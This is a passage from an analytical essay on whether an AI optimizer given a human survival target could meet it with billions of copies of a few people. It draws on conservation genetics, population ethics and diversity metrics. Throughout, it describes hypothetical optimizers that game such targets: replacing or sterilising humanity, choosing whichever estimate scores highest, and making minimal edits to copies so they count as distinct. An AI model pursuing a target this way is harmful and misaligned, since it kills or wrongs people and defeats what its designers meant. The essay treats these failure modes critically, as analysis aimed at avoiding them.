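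The guidelines also forbid assessors from using Ne to estimate the number of mature individuals. One reason is that Ne leaves out animals that could breed but currently do not. In many ant colonies only one queen breeds, but if she dies, the colony can raise another. These potential replacements make extinction less likely, so a measure of extinction risk should include them.

When it assesses a species' status, IUCN does not count captive populations or those that would die out within ten years without intensive help such as regular feeding. Reintroduced animals count only after they produce viable offspring, so a zoo could not improve a species' status just by releasing hundreds of sterile clones.

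### A genetic target that turned back into a headcount

In December 2022, countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a new global framework for protecting nature. One of its main indicators is the proportion of populations within a species that have an Ne above 500, the long-term threshold in the 50/500 rule. This indicator seems to capture what a headcount misses. The fish population in the earlier river example would fall short of the threshold after its Ne fell to 39, no matter how many fish the river held.

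But Ne is difficult to measure. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) explains that countries should report on at least 100 species, often with several populations each, and cannot realistically do genetic studies of them all. Countries may therefore estimate Ne from the census size, commonly as a tenth of it, so "Ne above 500" becomes "more than 5,000 individuals". By this method, a world of 8 billion copies of five people would have an Ne of 800 million.

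Mergeay and colleagues think the estimate is often good enough, since it only has to show whether a population's Ne is above or below 500. That is reasonable when animals breed in the usual way, but less so when people control the breeding. They mention a breed of nearly 700 horses with an Ne of only about two dozen, because a few popular stallions fathered so many of the foals. Estimating Ne as a tenth of the headcount would give about 70, which is above the short-term threshold of 50, when the breed was well below it.

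The indicator's developers recognise part of this problem. In *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation*, they say not to estimate Ne from a count if the population has recovered from a severe bottleneck. People can follow that advice only if they know about the bottleneck.

Genetic measurements could be open to manipulation too. In *Dealing With the Complexity of Effective Population Size in Conservation Practice*, Fedorca, Mergeay and colleagues (2024) warn that estimates of a population's effective size can differ by orders of magnitude depending on how researchers collect and analyse the samples. They say it has become fairly standard to try several methods and choose the numbers "that make sense". An optimizer allowed to choose the method could pick whichever one gave the highest estimate.

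Allendorf and colleagues objected in 2024 that even a perfect estimate of Ne would miss lost alleles. If overfishing reduced a population from 10 million fish to 10,000, its Ne would still be about 1,000 at the usual ratio, so it would pass the test, although it might have lost a great many rare alleles.

The developers agreed when they replied in March 2026, but they defended the indicator as a simple number that officials can understand. They said it shows whether a population can maintain the variation it has now, not how much it has already lost. They suggested that countries also report large falls in census size, take DNA from more animals and protect distinct populations across a species' range. Samples of a few dozen animals miss rare alleles, so earlier studies may have badly underestimated the losses. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the framework needs more official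 measures, as Allendorf and colleagues believe, or the existing one is enough if countries use it carefully.

The developers' defence exposes a problem with using Ne in a human survival target. When copies of five people replace everyone else, Ne in that generation is five, and the world fails the test. But if an optimizer then keeps making the five kinds of people in equal numbers and nobody has children, genetic drift stops. If Ne is defined by the rate at which genetic variety is lost, it is now infinite, and the same world passes. A test that measures only loss from now on can detect the destruction of variety while it is happening, but not afterwards.

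### What carries over to people

The most useful idea in the salmon cases is that who belongs to a group and how well the group is doing are separate questions. The 1998 coho listing settled both at once by leaving hatchery fish out. Under the 2005 policy, regulators included hatchery fish in the group and then assessed whether they were helping it. A survival target could likewise count every copy as a human being and separately measure how much human variety remains, so people could accept that clones are people and still say that a world of clones has lost something.

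The salmon policy's two grades of protection should not apply to copied people. The law can let people catch hatchery fish with clipped fins because it values them mainly for what they contribute to the population, but a copied person has a right to life even if she adds nothing to human variety.

The Ryman–Laikre formula applies to people as well as fish, as long as the copies have children. Suppose copies of five people supply half of the parents of the next generation, and billions of other people supply the rest. The formula's second term is then almost zero, and Ne is about 5/0.25, or 20. That generation would lose about 2.5% of its heterozygosity, although the billions of other people would still carry most of the rare alleles. A few copies in a large population would do little harm, and copies of someone whose genes would otherwise soon disappear could help, as Willa's clones did for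 the ferrets.

"Wild" is harder to apply to people. Salmon can live without human help, so conservationists can ask whether a population would last if the hatcheries closed. People have always depended on other people, and many need medicine to stay alive, so living without help is not a test of whether humanity is doing well. A closer equivalent is whether the population would last if the optimizer stopped making copies. Copies of one woman would probably die out within a lifetime, while copies of both men and women could continue, but with heavy inbreeding.

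The salmon disputes also differ from the thought experiment because hatcheries mostly raised fish for people to catch or to rebuild wild runs, not to meet a legal quota. The accusation of gaming concerned the counting rule. Earthjustice says the government wanted to include hatchery fish to hide the condition of the wild ones. Judges could respond by asking what Congress had meant the law to do, and officials could change the policy when they lost. This took from 2001 to 2009, and the rivers still had salmon at the end. An optimizer given a human survival target might replace most of humanity before people had settled what the target meant.

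## Is a population of copies worse if everyone in it lives well?

Suppose all 8 billion people in the five-person world are healthy and happy, and doctors have dealt with the genetic dangers of a uniform population. Someone may still think this world is worse than today's because people died and copies replaced them, or because human variety was lost. Either loss can happen without the other. For example, an optimizer that killed everyone alive and replaced them with 8 billion equally varied strangers would murder 8 billion people without reducing human variety.

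### Lost people and lost variety

| Route to the five-person world | Loss of people | Loss of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The optimizer kills nearly everyone | Nearly all of it, at once |
| Succession | Nobody dies early | Nearly all of it, over a lifetime |
| Restoration | A disaster kills nearly everyone, and the optimizer may or may not have caused it | The disaster removes it before the copying starts |

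If the optimizer kills people and replaces them with copies, the killing is wrong however much or little variety is worth. A woman it kills loses the rest of her life, and the happiness of the copy who takes her place does not compensate her. The same would be true if she had an identical twin who survived, even though her death would then remove hardly any variety.

People who judge outcomes only by how much happiness they contain have trouble explaining why it would be wrong to kill people and replace them with copies, because the copies might be happier than the dead would have been. They can point to the victims' terror, but a sudden, painless killing would cause very little. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) cites several philosophers who think there can be reasons not to replace a valuable thing even with something of greater value. A right not to be killed would also explain why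 the killing is wrong.

Replacing a population with copies wrongs its members if the optimizer sterilises them. If they prefer not to have children, nobody is wronged in that way, and the only remaining objection is the loss of variety.

When the optimizer restores the population after a natural pandemic, it harms nobody, and copies who enjoy their lives are surely better than an almost empty planet. One could still criticise it for making copies when it might have helped the five survivors have children, who would at least have differed from their parents, or used frozen embryos from other families.

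### Two worlds of excellent lives

*The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), an essay by philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, isolates the value of variety by comparing two worlds in which nobody kills anyone. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, some slightly better than others, and hardly any two are alike. Homogeneity has just as many people, but they are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety and live that person's life.

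MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but he shows that two widely accepted principles imply the opposite. Both concern welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it.

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and one of the worlds is better for somebody and worse for nobody, that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

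A small example, with invented numbers, shows how the argument runs:

1. A violinist, a farmer and a surgeon have welfare of 96, 98 and 100.
2. Raise the violinist and the farmer to 100 without changing what kind of life they lead. By Pareto, this makes the world better.
3. Now compare that world with one containing three copies of the surgeon, each at 100. Both have three people at 100, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
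4. The world of three surgeons is therefore better than the original world.

The same steps work for billions of people. Anyone who prefers Variety has to reject one of them, most obviously step 3, where the violinist and the farmer disappear. Anonymity allows the swap because it depends only on welfare levels. MacAskill would keep both Anonymity and Pareto but apply them only to comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same. Pareto needs the restriction too, because without it, making everyone slightly happier by making their lives alike would always be an improvement.

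### Why fixed resources favour copies

On the total view, an outcome is better if its sum of welfare is larger. Suppose a civilisation has enough energy to run a million emulated lives. The best kind of life it can create has a welfare of 100, and the next best has 99. A million lives of the best kind add up to 100 million, while an even mixture of the two adds up to 99.5 million. Replacing a life of the best kind with one of the second kind lowers the total by one, so the best possible population contains only lives of the best kind.

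The average view, which ranks outcomes by welfare per person, gives the same answer because each of those lives also lowers the average. Concern for equality gives no reason to prefer a mixture either, since identical lives are perfectly equal. If two kinds of life tied for best, all these views would permit a mixture but not favor it.

When some lives need more resources than others, on the total view it is best to create whichever kind produces the most welfare per unit of resources. Copying also avoids having to scan a new person for each emulation. An AI whose goal was human happiness could therefore fill the world with copies even if it had no target for the number of people.

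### Is variety good in itself?

MacAskill asks readers to imagine a moment of falling in love, or of creative insight, that is more wonderful than anything people have felt so far but very slightly less good than another moment that would take the same resources. A civilisation that maximised welfare would repeat the better moment almost endlessly and never create the slightly worse one, which he feels as a tremendous loss.

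He also asks whether, if you could live for an extraordinarily long time, you would rather repeat the best possible experience without ever getting bored or have a great many different experiences that were nearly as good. He thinks most people would choose the different ones. One traditional way to judge an outcome is to imagine living every life in it. If you do, a preference for variety within a life becomes a preference for variety between lives. Yudkowsky's worry in *Value is Fragile* about a future without boredom draws on a similar preference.

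This argument depends on treating separate people as stages of one long life. A woman who relives the same day a thousand times misses 999 other days she could have had, but when a thousand copies each live that day once, none of them repeats it.

MacAskill's comparison with art has a similar weakness. He suggests that Michelangelo's *David* has more value than any replica, and that reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. But people value a statue partly for what it offers viewers, whereas a life matters to the person living it.

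According to the principle of plenitude, which MacAskill traces to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile being, not only the best kind. Leibniz thought that filling a library with a thousand fine copies of Virgil would be a kind of poverty. Thomas Aquinas, whom Hong quotes, wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels need not be better than an angel and a stone. Aquinas's example is closer to copying than Leibniz's, because it keeps the number of things fixed and gives up something better for something different. But his reasons may not carry over to welfare, since stones have no welfare.

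### The Saturation View

MacAskill's theory starts from a map of every possible kind of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds "intensity" in proportion to its welfare, most at its own point on the map and less at nearby points. A function then converts the intensity at each point into value. The function is concave, so each extra unit of intensity adds less value than the one before, and it is bounded, so the value at any point can approach a ceiling but never pass it. The value of the world is the sum of these values across the map, minus a similar sum for bad experiences.

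He compares the map to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Sending more current to the lamps over the red part makes that part brighter, up to a point, but the green part stays dark.

A simple function illustrates the arithmetic. MacAskill uses the same one, in different units, in a simplified example of his theory:

value of one type = x / (1 + x/100)

Here x is the total welfare of all experiences of that type, and the ceiling for each type is 100. The table shows 1,000 units of welfare divided equally among types that are too far apart to affect one another.

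| Number of types | Welfare in each | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 91 | 91 |
| 5 | 200 | 67 | 333 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 990 |

With a single type, even a million units of welfare would be worth slightly less than 100. Only adding new types can raise the total much above 100.

At this scale, the function penalises repetition much sooner than MacAskill would. By default, he expects the first copies of an experience to lose almost no value and the penalty to become serious only at enormous numbers. He considers the possibility that a type of experience might need about 10^36 repetitions to reach half its maximum value. If each waking second counts as one experience, 8 billion people who live for eighty years have only about 10^19 experiences in total. On those figures, the five-person world would be worth almost as much as a world of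 8 billion different people with the same welfare. The Saturation View would count heavily against copying only if an optimizer filled a large part of the universe with copies.

By default, he counts experiences instead of whole lives, which also makes the five-person world look better. Five people with 1.6 billion copies each could still fall in love, climb mountains and study mathematics. If the copies were clones, they would grow up in different families and have a still wider range of experiences. Emulations running the same program in lockstep would have the narrowest range. A reader commenting on the Forethought newsletter describes a "master of all trades" whose life contains every major kind of good experience, and asks how bad it would be to copy that life for ever.

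Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, prefers to measure variety by counting lives rather than experiences. He describes two worlds in which Abe, Betty and Caleb have three experiences each, and each of three kinds of experience occurs three times. In the first world, everyone has one experience of each kind, in the same order, so their lives are identical. In the second, no two lives match. The worlds are equally varied if we count experiences, but the second is more varied if we count lives. Livermore doubts that anyone can divide a life into separate experiences, since so much of what people feel depends on what happened to them before.

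MacAskill avoids counting lives because of the effect on people who already exist. Counting could favour helping someone with a very unusual life over someone worse off whose life resembled many others, even when the second person would benefit more.

Part of the theory's appeal is that it helps with an older problem, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies that for any population of wonderful lives, there is a better, much larger one made up entirely of lives barely worth living. On the Saturation View, barely good experiences can light up only a small part of the map, so no number of them is enough. But MacAskill has to assume this limit, and he defends it partly on the grounds that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. His version still favours some huge populations whose lives mix great joy with almost as much misery.

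Suffering poses a harder problem. If repeated suffering counts for less and less, adding a vast amount of it to a world that already contains enough could be acceptable for the sake of one barely good experience. If there is no limit to how bad suffering can be in total, a tiny chance of an immense amount of it can outweigh a near-certainty of bliss for everyone. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. Livermore thinks the most plausible approach is to count suffering in full, however common it is.

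### How much is a second copy worth?

*Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) describes a choice that removes most of the practical differences between copies and different people. Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Doctors can scan them and continue their lives as emulations on sealed computers, where nobody outside will ever observe them. The doctors can run N identical copies of Alice's life or run one life each for N different people. All the lives would be equally good.

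Kent sees no reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another, but he thinks repetition may matter. On the stronger view, which he calls "replication futility", running Alice's life N times is worth no more than running it once. On the weaker view, "replication inferiority", the repeats add some value, but the N runs are worth less than N different lives. He finds it hard to avoid thinking that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people.

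Unification, the view that identical brain states produce only one experience, is one reason to accept replication futility. But Kent points out that someone could accept that there are N separate experiences and still think repeating them adds nothing.

He also suggests that it may be unfair to give Alice N lives when N people could have had one each. That is a good reason to choose different people, but it has little to do with variety, because it would apply just as much if Alice's N lives were all different.

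Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* reaches a similar view from a choice about survival. In its example, you learn that your whole world is a simulation and that 100 identical copies of it are running in sync. The organisation responsible has nearly run out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one going until the end of the universe, or take a bet with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so someone who adds up lives should be indifferent. Dai would rather keep one copy for certain, and concludes that further identical copies add little.

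A commenter attributed this to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid risks with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so for the same explanation to work here, the first copy would have to be worth more than the others. Dai was troubled that the idea seems to imply we shouldn't much mind dying in this branch of quantum physics if identical copies of us exist in other branches.

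The table compares what these views imply about identical lives of equal welfare.

| View | Value of a second identical life | Value of the billionth |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Same as the first | Same as the first |
| Replication futility | None | None |
| Replication inferiority | Less than the first | Less than the first |
| Saturation View with MacAskill's defaults | Almost the same as the first | Almost the same as the first |

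Kent's and Dai's examples involve copies whose lives match exactly, so they have little direct bearing on clones. But Kent extends his argument to near-copies. He reasons that briefly seeing a pixel in a slightly different shade can hardly turn an emulation's life from a worthless repeat into one of full value.

### Clones and groups

Livermore's main example involves clones. A society is sending ships to other stars, each carrying frozen embryos that will grow into a colony of about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits each of a million embryos into identical copies, so that every ship carries a matching set. Under the Unique Plan, each ship carries different embryos, but the society can afford fewer ships.

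Livermore grants that the Identical Plan produces more total welfare, even after allowing for the risk that one problem destroys every colony. He also assumes that the colonists don't mind having counterparts elsewhere. He still thinks the greater variety of experience is a reason to prefer the Unique Plan, though he doesn't say how much welfare he would give up for it. Every colonist lives among a million different people, so the example rules out the objection that life among copies would be dull.

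Hong imagines digital minds that turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans do. On the total view, it would be best to give them all resources and let humanity end. Most rival theories either have the same implication or don't imply that this would be worse. Hong's alternative, group prioritarianism, is to add up the welfare within each group, apply a concave function to each total, and add the results. If the function is a square root, humans should get about 0.1% of all resources, and if it is a logarithm, they should get half.

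Group prioritarianism protects human variety only if the people who disappear belong to separate groups that matter. Hong has no full theory of which groups matter, but he suggests looking for divisions that help to explain large gaps in welfare. If everyone in the five-person world lives equally well, there are no such divisions among them. He also allows that a minority such as the Cantonese speakers of China can matter as a group even when it is as well off as the majority. If cultures count too, succession would harm every culture that died out, even though nobody died early. Hong doesn't think creating a new group makes the world better, so his theory gives more reason to preserve existing ways of life than to invent others.

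### Who gains from variety?

In a comment on the Forethought newsletter, Thornley says he finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better than Variety. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's better. The universe becomes more varied, but no one in it benefits from this. He cites Bostrom's remark that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

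MacAskill replied that his claim was about "the pattern of value in the world", not about anyone being better off. *The Reified Referent*, a later essay that sides with Thornley, argues that this reply amounts to counting the experience of a fictional character. MacAskill compares his view to valuing nature. Someone who values wild places for their own sake can think a world without them is worse, even if everyone in it is slightly happier. The comparison shows that his position is coherent, but it won't persuade people who think only welfare matters.

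Part of Thornley's objection depends on the same people existing in both worlds, which they don't in most versions of the copying case. If an optimizer creates a different man instead of one more copy, it harms no one, because the copy never exists to be made worse off. Thornley can still say that choosing variety doesn't benefit anyone either, which is harder to answer.

### The uses of human difference

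Variety may be valuable only for what it leads to. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that MacAskill is wrong to treat it as an end in itself. The essay draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought people need varied situations to develop, and on John Stuart Mill, who thought societies learn which lives are worth living by letting people try different ones. Much of this knowledge is scattered among traders, craftspeople and families, and no planner could collect it all. People also work out what is worth wanting by arguing with those who disagree, which would be difficult if everyone started with the same opinions.

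Differences between people are also useful because people who differ make different mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all the voters are copies of one person and always agree, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. With 8 billion voters copied equally from five people, and every copy agreeing with its original, it will be right 68% of the time. Real copies would sometimes disagree, especially clones with different upbringings, so these numbers exaggerate the problem. But adding more copies would do little to correct a mistake that they all tended to make.

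Variety also affects friendship and love. Another comment on the Forethought newsletter points out that if everybody in Homogeneity has the same life as the best-off person in Variety, they all believe they have friends who don't exist. Without that deception, they live among duplicates of themselves and never meet anyone different. On many accounts of welfare, their lives would therefore be worse than those of people in Variety. This could explain the preference for Variety even if variety has no value in itself.

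MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful and is a sensible hedge when nobody is sure what is valuable. He says Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for these benefits. It is hard to know how much weight to give that reaction, because people have only ever lived in a world where variety was useful, and they may go on feeling its loss even when they are asked to ignore its uses in a thought experiment.

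The practical benefits of variety are a strong reason to doubt that everyone in a five-person world would live as well as people could in a varied one. These benefits may be smaller in a world run by a very capable AI, which could make discoveries and check for errors without human help. But the AI could not so easily replace the pleasure of getting to know someone unlike yourself, or decide for people what they ought to want.

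### Is a familiar joy worth less?

One reader of the Forethought newsletter has an identical twin whose life is very similar to his, and asks whether he has less moral worth than other people. McGinn comes close to saying yes in *The Value of a Life*. He thinks the existence of people just like you can undermine the value of your life, much as the extinction of a bird species would be less bad if an indistinguishable species survived.

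This is hard to accept about a particular person. If a woman is enjoying a concert, her pleasure is no weaker because someone in another city felt the same thing last year. MacAskill's view allows that the concert is just as good for her, but implies that her enjoyment may add less to the value of the world as a whole. With his default settings, the reduction for one pair of twins would be far too small to notice.

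The distinction is harder to maintain when people need help. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either a small group with a rare culture or an equal number of people from a large, uniform one. The value of variety gives a reason to save the small group, but this conflicts with treating everyone with equal respect. Livermore allows that equal respect may be decisive. He thinks variety could matter more in allocating a scarce fertility treatment, which affects who will be born. If the same applies to copies, an optimizer could have a reason to create different people, but no reason to rescue a copy last.

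Kent warns that any measure of how similar people are could become a coded way to dehumanise disliked groups. He thinks it plausible that a sensible measure would treat any two people alive today as infinitely different, so none of them would lose value by resembling others.

It is also odd for the value of a new life to depend on people it will never affect. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears raise this objection in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* against a different theory, which adds up the average welfare of each generation. The Saturation View, which Tarsney is helping to develop, faces a version of the objection, since distant aliens might already have had every experience that a new person would have. MacAskill answers that each experience affects only a tiny region of the map, so most distant lives make no difference. He also finds it natural that trillions of earlier replicas of an Egyptian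 society would be a reason to create something new instead.

That answer works less well in an infinite universe, where every kind of experience may already have occurred infinitely often. In the simplest version of the theory, one more good life then adds nothing. MacAskill leans towards a version in which that life adds an infinitely small amount, enough to break ties.

An objection on the newsletter gives an extreme example. If many people had already enjoyed a certain kind of bliss, MacAskill's theory implies that it could be better to give one person the first M&M anyone had ever eaten than to give that bliss to vast numbers of others. MacAskill can reply that such cases arise only when a type is close to its ceiling, which would take astronomical numbers on his defaults, but they remain possible within his theory.

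### Variety and inequality

Someone who values variety might also end up favouring inequality. Suppose a billion people lead similar, moderately good lives, and a little extra wealth becomes available. Sharing it would give everyone slightly more of what they already have, while giving it all to one person might create a tycoon's life, which would be new to that world. Kent notices a related problem with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything. Valuing variety strengthens the monster's claim to those resources, because it is unique and humans resemble one another.

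MacAskill's theory has a partial defence, because a person's level of welfare is not part of the type. Making the tycoon happier adds no variety unless it also changes what his experiences are like. The theory can also give extra weight to people with low welfare by letting each further unit of welfare add less intensity as a person becomes better off. But if great wealth brought new kinds of experience, an unequal world could still be better under the theory than an equal one.

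Hong's theory has the same difficulty with groups. He describes a few extremely well-off royals and an immense population whose lives are barely worth living. The masses are so numerous that their total welfare can exceed that of the royals, which makes the royals the worse-off group under the theory. It could then be better to create one more royal with a merely acceptable life than to double the welfare of everyone else. Hong considers measuring group welfare so that adding people to a large group counts for less, but every method he knows of also has awkward results.

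## Can the criterion be rewritten so that copies do not satisfy it?

Anyone who thinks a world of copies would be a loss could try to reword the survival target so that such a world fails it. Some rewordings require variety among the people alive. Others limit what the optimizer may do, protect particular people, or require the optimizer to respect what its designers meant.

### Distinct humans

The smallest change is to require that at least N distinct humans are alive. If "distinct" means only "not exactly alike", this rules out very little besides emulations that run in lockstep. Clones already differ slightly, because cells pick up mutations as they divide. If the optimizer needed more reliable differences, it could find 33 places in the genome where either of two DNA letters is harmless. These allow about 8.6 billion combinations, so every copy of one woman could have a unique genome.

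Chemists have seen a similar rule fail. Researchers who write programs to invent molecules often score them on novelty, the share of molecules missing from the database the program learned from, and uniqueness, the share that do not repeat one another. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* introduced AddCarbon, a deliberately trivial program that inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) reports that AddCarbon scored 99.94% for novelty and 99.86% for uniqueness, and that all its molecules were chemically valid. Most of the elaborate machine-learning systems in the comparison scored about the same, so the scores could not be used to distinguish them from a trivial program.

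*An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* calls this the "copy problem". The tests check only for exact matches, so the smallest edit passes. *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that AddCarbon's molecules have no practical use. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still reports novelty and uniqueness, but mainly to check that its program is not memorising or repeating molecules.

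AddCarbon's inventors wanted to expose the weakness, but other chemists use small edits as a practical method. When the method in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) generates a molecule that is already in a database, it changes the molecule just enough to produce one that isn't. That is a sensible way to obey a novelty rule, and an optimizer told to produce distinct humans could likewise make a minimal change to each copy.

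A stricter rule could require a minimum difference between any two people, but the optimizer would then make copies that differ by just over the minimum. The number of distinct people might also depend on the order of counting. Suppose Ann is too similar to Beth to count separately, and Beth is too similar to Cara, but Ann and Cara are different enough. A census taker who rejects anyone too similar to a person already met will count one distinct person in the order Ann, Beth, Cara, but two in the order Ann, Cara, Beth.

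Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, found this fault in a standard test for computer-generated crystals, although shuffling 10,000 real samples changed the score only slightly. They also found that the program with the best score on the yes-or-no test did poorly when they measured how much its crystals differed. It produced few exact duplicates, but many of its crystals were similar.

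A rule that requires a minimum difference between people would also exclude one of each pair of identical twins. If the rule made an exception for twins, clones could claim the same exception.

### An effective number of people

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, points out that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so it is arguably more accurate to say that there is effectively one. Ecologists express this idea with the Hill number:

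effective number = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Here p_i is the share of the population that belongs to type i, and the sum runs over all the types. In the copying case, a type is one original together with all of that person's exact copies. The number q, which the user chooses, sets how much rare types count. At q = 0 every type counts once, however rare it is. At q = 2 the formula gives one divided by the chance that two people drawn at random belong to the same type. (At q = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so ecologists use the value it approaches as q gets close to 1.)

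The result can be read as a headcount because, as *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains, a population with a Hill number of h is as diverse as one with h equally common species. In the five-person world, each type has a share of 0.2, the squared shares add up to 0.2, and the effective number of people at q = 2 is 1/0.2, or 5.

| Population | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
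|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion different people | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Five people with 1.6 billion copies each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 999 people without copies, plus 999,001 copies of one person | 1,000 | 1.015 | 1.002 |
| 1 million people with 8,000 copies each | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

The third row shows why q matters. If a target demanded an effective number of 1,000 at q = 0, an optimizer could keep 1,000 different people and fill the rest of the world with copies of one of them. At q = 2 that world scores only 1.002. But a high q gives little protection to the 999 people without copies, since killing them all would lower the score only to 1. Leinster says that no value of q is right or wrong, and that scientists choose different values for different purposes. A survival target could set minimum scores at both q = 0 and q = 2.

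Such a target would stop an optimizer from meeting the headcount with copies of five people. It would still allow the world in the last row, in which the optimizer keeps a million people, lets everyone else die and makes 8,000 copies of each survivor. Raising the floor to nearly the present population would prevent that, but then humanity could fail the test just because people had fewer children.

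Near-copies are a more basic problem because the Hill number treats any two types as wholly different. 8 billion clones, each with a different edit to one or two DNA letters, would get the same perfect score as 8 billion strangers.

### Allowing for similarity

Leinster and the mathematical biologist Christina Cobbold proposed a remedy in 2012. Give every pair of people a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). A person's "ordinariness" is her average similarity to everyone in the population, including herself. At q = 2, the effective number is one divided by the average similarity of two people drawn at random. The general formula is:

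effective number = (Σ p_i × o_i^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

where o_i is the ordinariness of type i. If different types have no similarity at all, o_i equals p_i and the formula becomes the Hill number again.

Suppose there are k equally common people, and any two of them have the same similarity s. Each person has a similarity of 1 to herself and s to the other k − 1, so her ordinariness is (1 + (k − 1)s)/k. Everyone is equally ordinary, so q makes no difference, and:

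effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1)s)

A million near-copies with a similarity of 0.99 now score about 1.01, as the designers of a survival target would want. But 8 billion ordinary people with a similarity of 0.5 score only about 2, and five originals with the same similarity to one another score 1.67, however many exact copies they have. Five originals would therefore be enough to meet a target of 80% of today's variety, and 99 would be enough to meet a target of 99%.

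Choosing a lower similarity, s, between people raises the score only up to a ceiling of 1/s. Leinster suggests setting s by asking how many species a balanced pair amounts to. If the answer is d, then s is 2/d − 1. Even if two strangers count as 1.9 people, s is 1/19, and no population of such strangers can score more than 19. For 8 billion people to score a million, s would have to be about one in a million. If s were the share of DNA letters that two people have in common, about 99.9%, all of humanity would score 1.001.

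Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that copes better with large populations. It starts from a table of the similarities between every pair among n people, with each entry divided by n. The eigenvalues of this table are numbers that show how the population spreads over independent directions of difference. They add up to 1, so the formula can treat them like the shares of different types:

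Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues. The score is 1 if everyone is identical and n if nobody has anything in common with anybody else. With 8 billion people at a similarity of 0.5, half of the total falls on what they all share and the other half spreads thinly over billions of directions. The Vendi score is then about 179,000.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of website designs, uses a version of the Vendi score with q = 2, which gives much less weight to those thin directions. The table compares the three measures, assuming that different people have a similarity of 0.5.

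| Population | Leinster and Cobbold's measure | Vendi score | Vendi score with q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion different people | 2 | 179,000 | 4 |
| Five people with 1.6 billion exact copies each | 1.67 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 million near-copies of one person (similarity 0.99) | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.02 |

All three measures rank the populations in the same order, but only the ordinary Vendi score leaves a wide gap between humanity and five people. On these figures, a floor of 100,000 would easily exclude the five-person world.

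Applying that floor would be difficult. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the computation needed for the score generally grows with the cube of the number of items, so nobody could calculate it directly for 8 billion people. A random sample of 10,000 different people would score only 200. A sample of the same size from a world of a million originals with 8,000 copies each would score almost the same, because only about 50 of its 50 million possible pairs would be two copies of the same person. A sample's score could therefore reveal the five-person world, but it would hardly change if copies of a million people replaced everyone else.

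### Which differences count?

None of these formulas defines similarity. Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the definition, and present this as an advantage because people can then measure whatever kind of diversity interests them.

The choice of similarity values can change which community counts as more diverse. Leinster uses counts of six butterfly species from the canopy and the understorey of a rain forest in Ecuador. If every species is treated as wholly different from the rest, at q = 2 the canopy has an effective 3.7 species and the understorey 3.2. If species in the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the figures become 2.4 and 2.8. The understorey is then more diverse because most of the canopy's butterflies belong to three closely related species.

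*One Tool, One Taste?* reports an effective number of 6, 8 or 12 designs for the same 73 websites, depending on the measure. Cropping the page images raised the highest figure from 12 to as much as 16.3.

Leinster calls such disagreements "a feature, not a bug", because it is interesting to learn that a community has become more varied in its genes and less varied in its forms. He also argues that leaving similarity out doesn't avoid the choice, since it amounts to assuming that different species have nothing in common. That is a good answer for a scientist, who can report several measures side by side, but the designer of a target has to choose which ones the optimizer must satisfy, and any differences the target doesn't reward may disappear. An optimizer given a target that measures genes could raise 8 billion genetically varied people with the same schooling and opinions, while clones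 with different upbringings could score well on a target that measures opinions and skills.

Someone would also have to decide how alike two real people are and give the answer to a machine with power over both. Kent worries that such a measure could dehumanise disliked groups, and this worry is more serious in that setting than in a philosophy paper.

### Asking for as much variety as possible

A designer who could not choose a minimum level of variety might tell the optimizer to maximize variety instead. The presence of ordinary people can then lower the score. Suppose a population has three equally common kinds of people. The middle kind has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the others, which have a similarity of 0.4 to each other. Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives an effective number of 1.29 at q = 2. If the optimizer removes the middle kind and divides the population equally between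 the other two, the effective number rises to 1.43. The Vendi score also rises, from 1.79 to 1.84.

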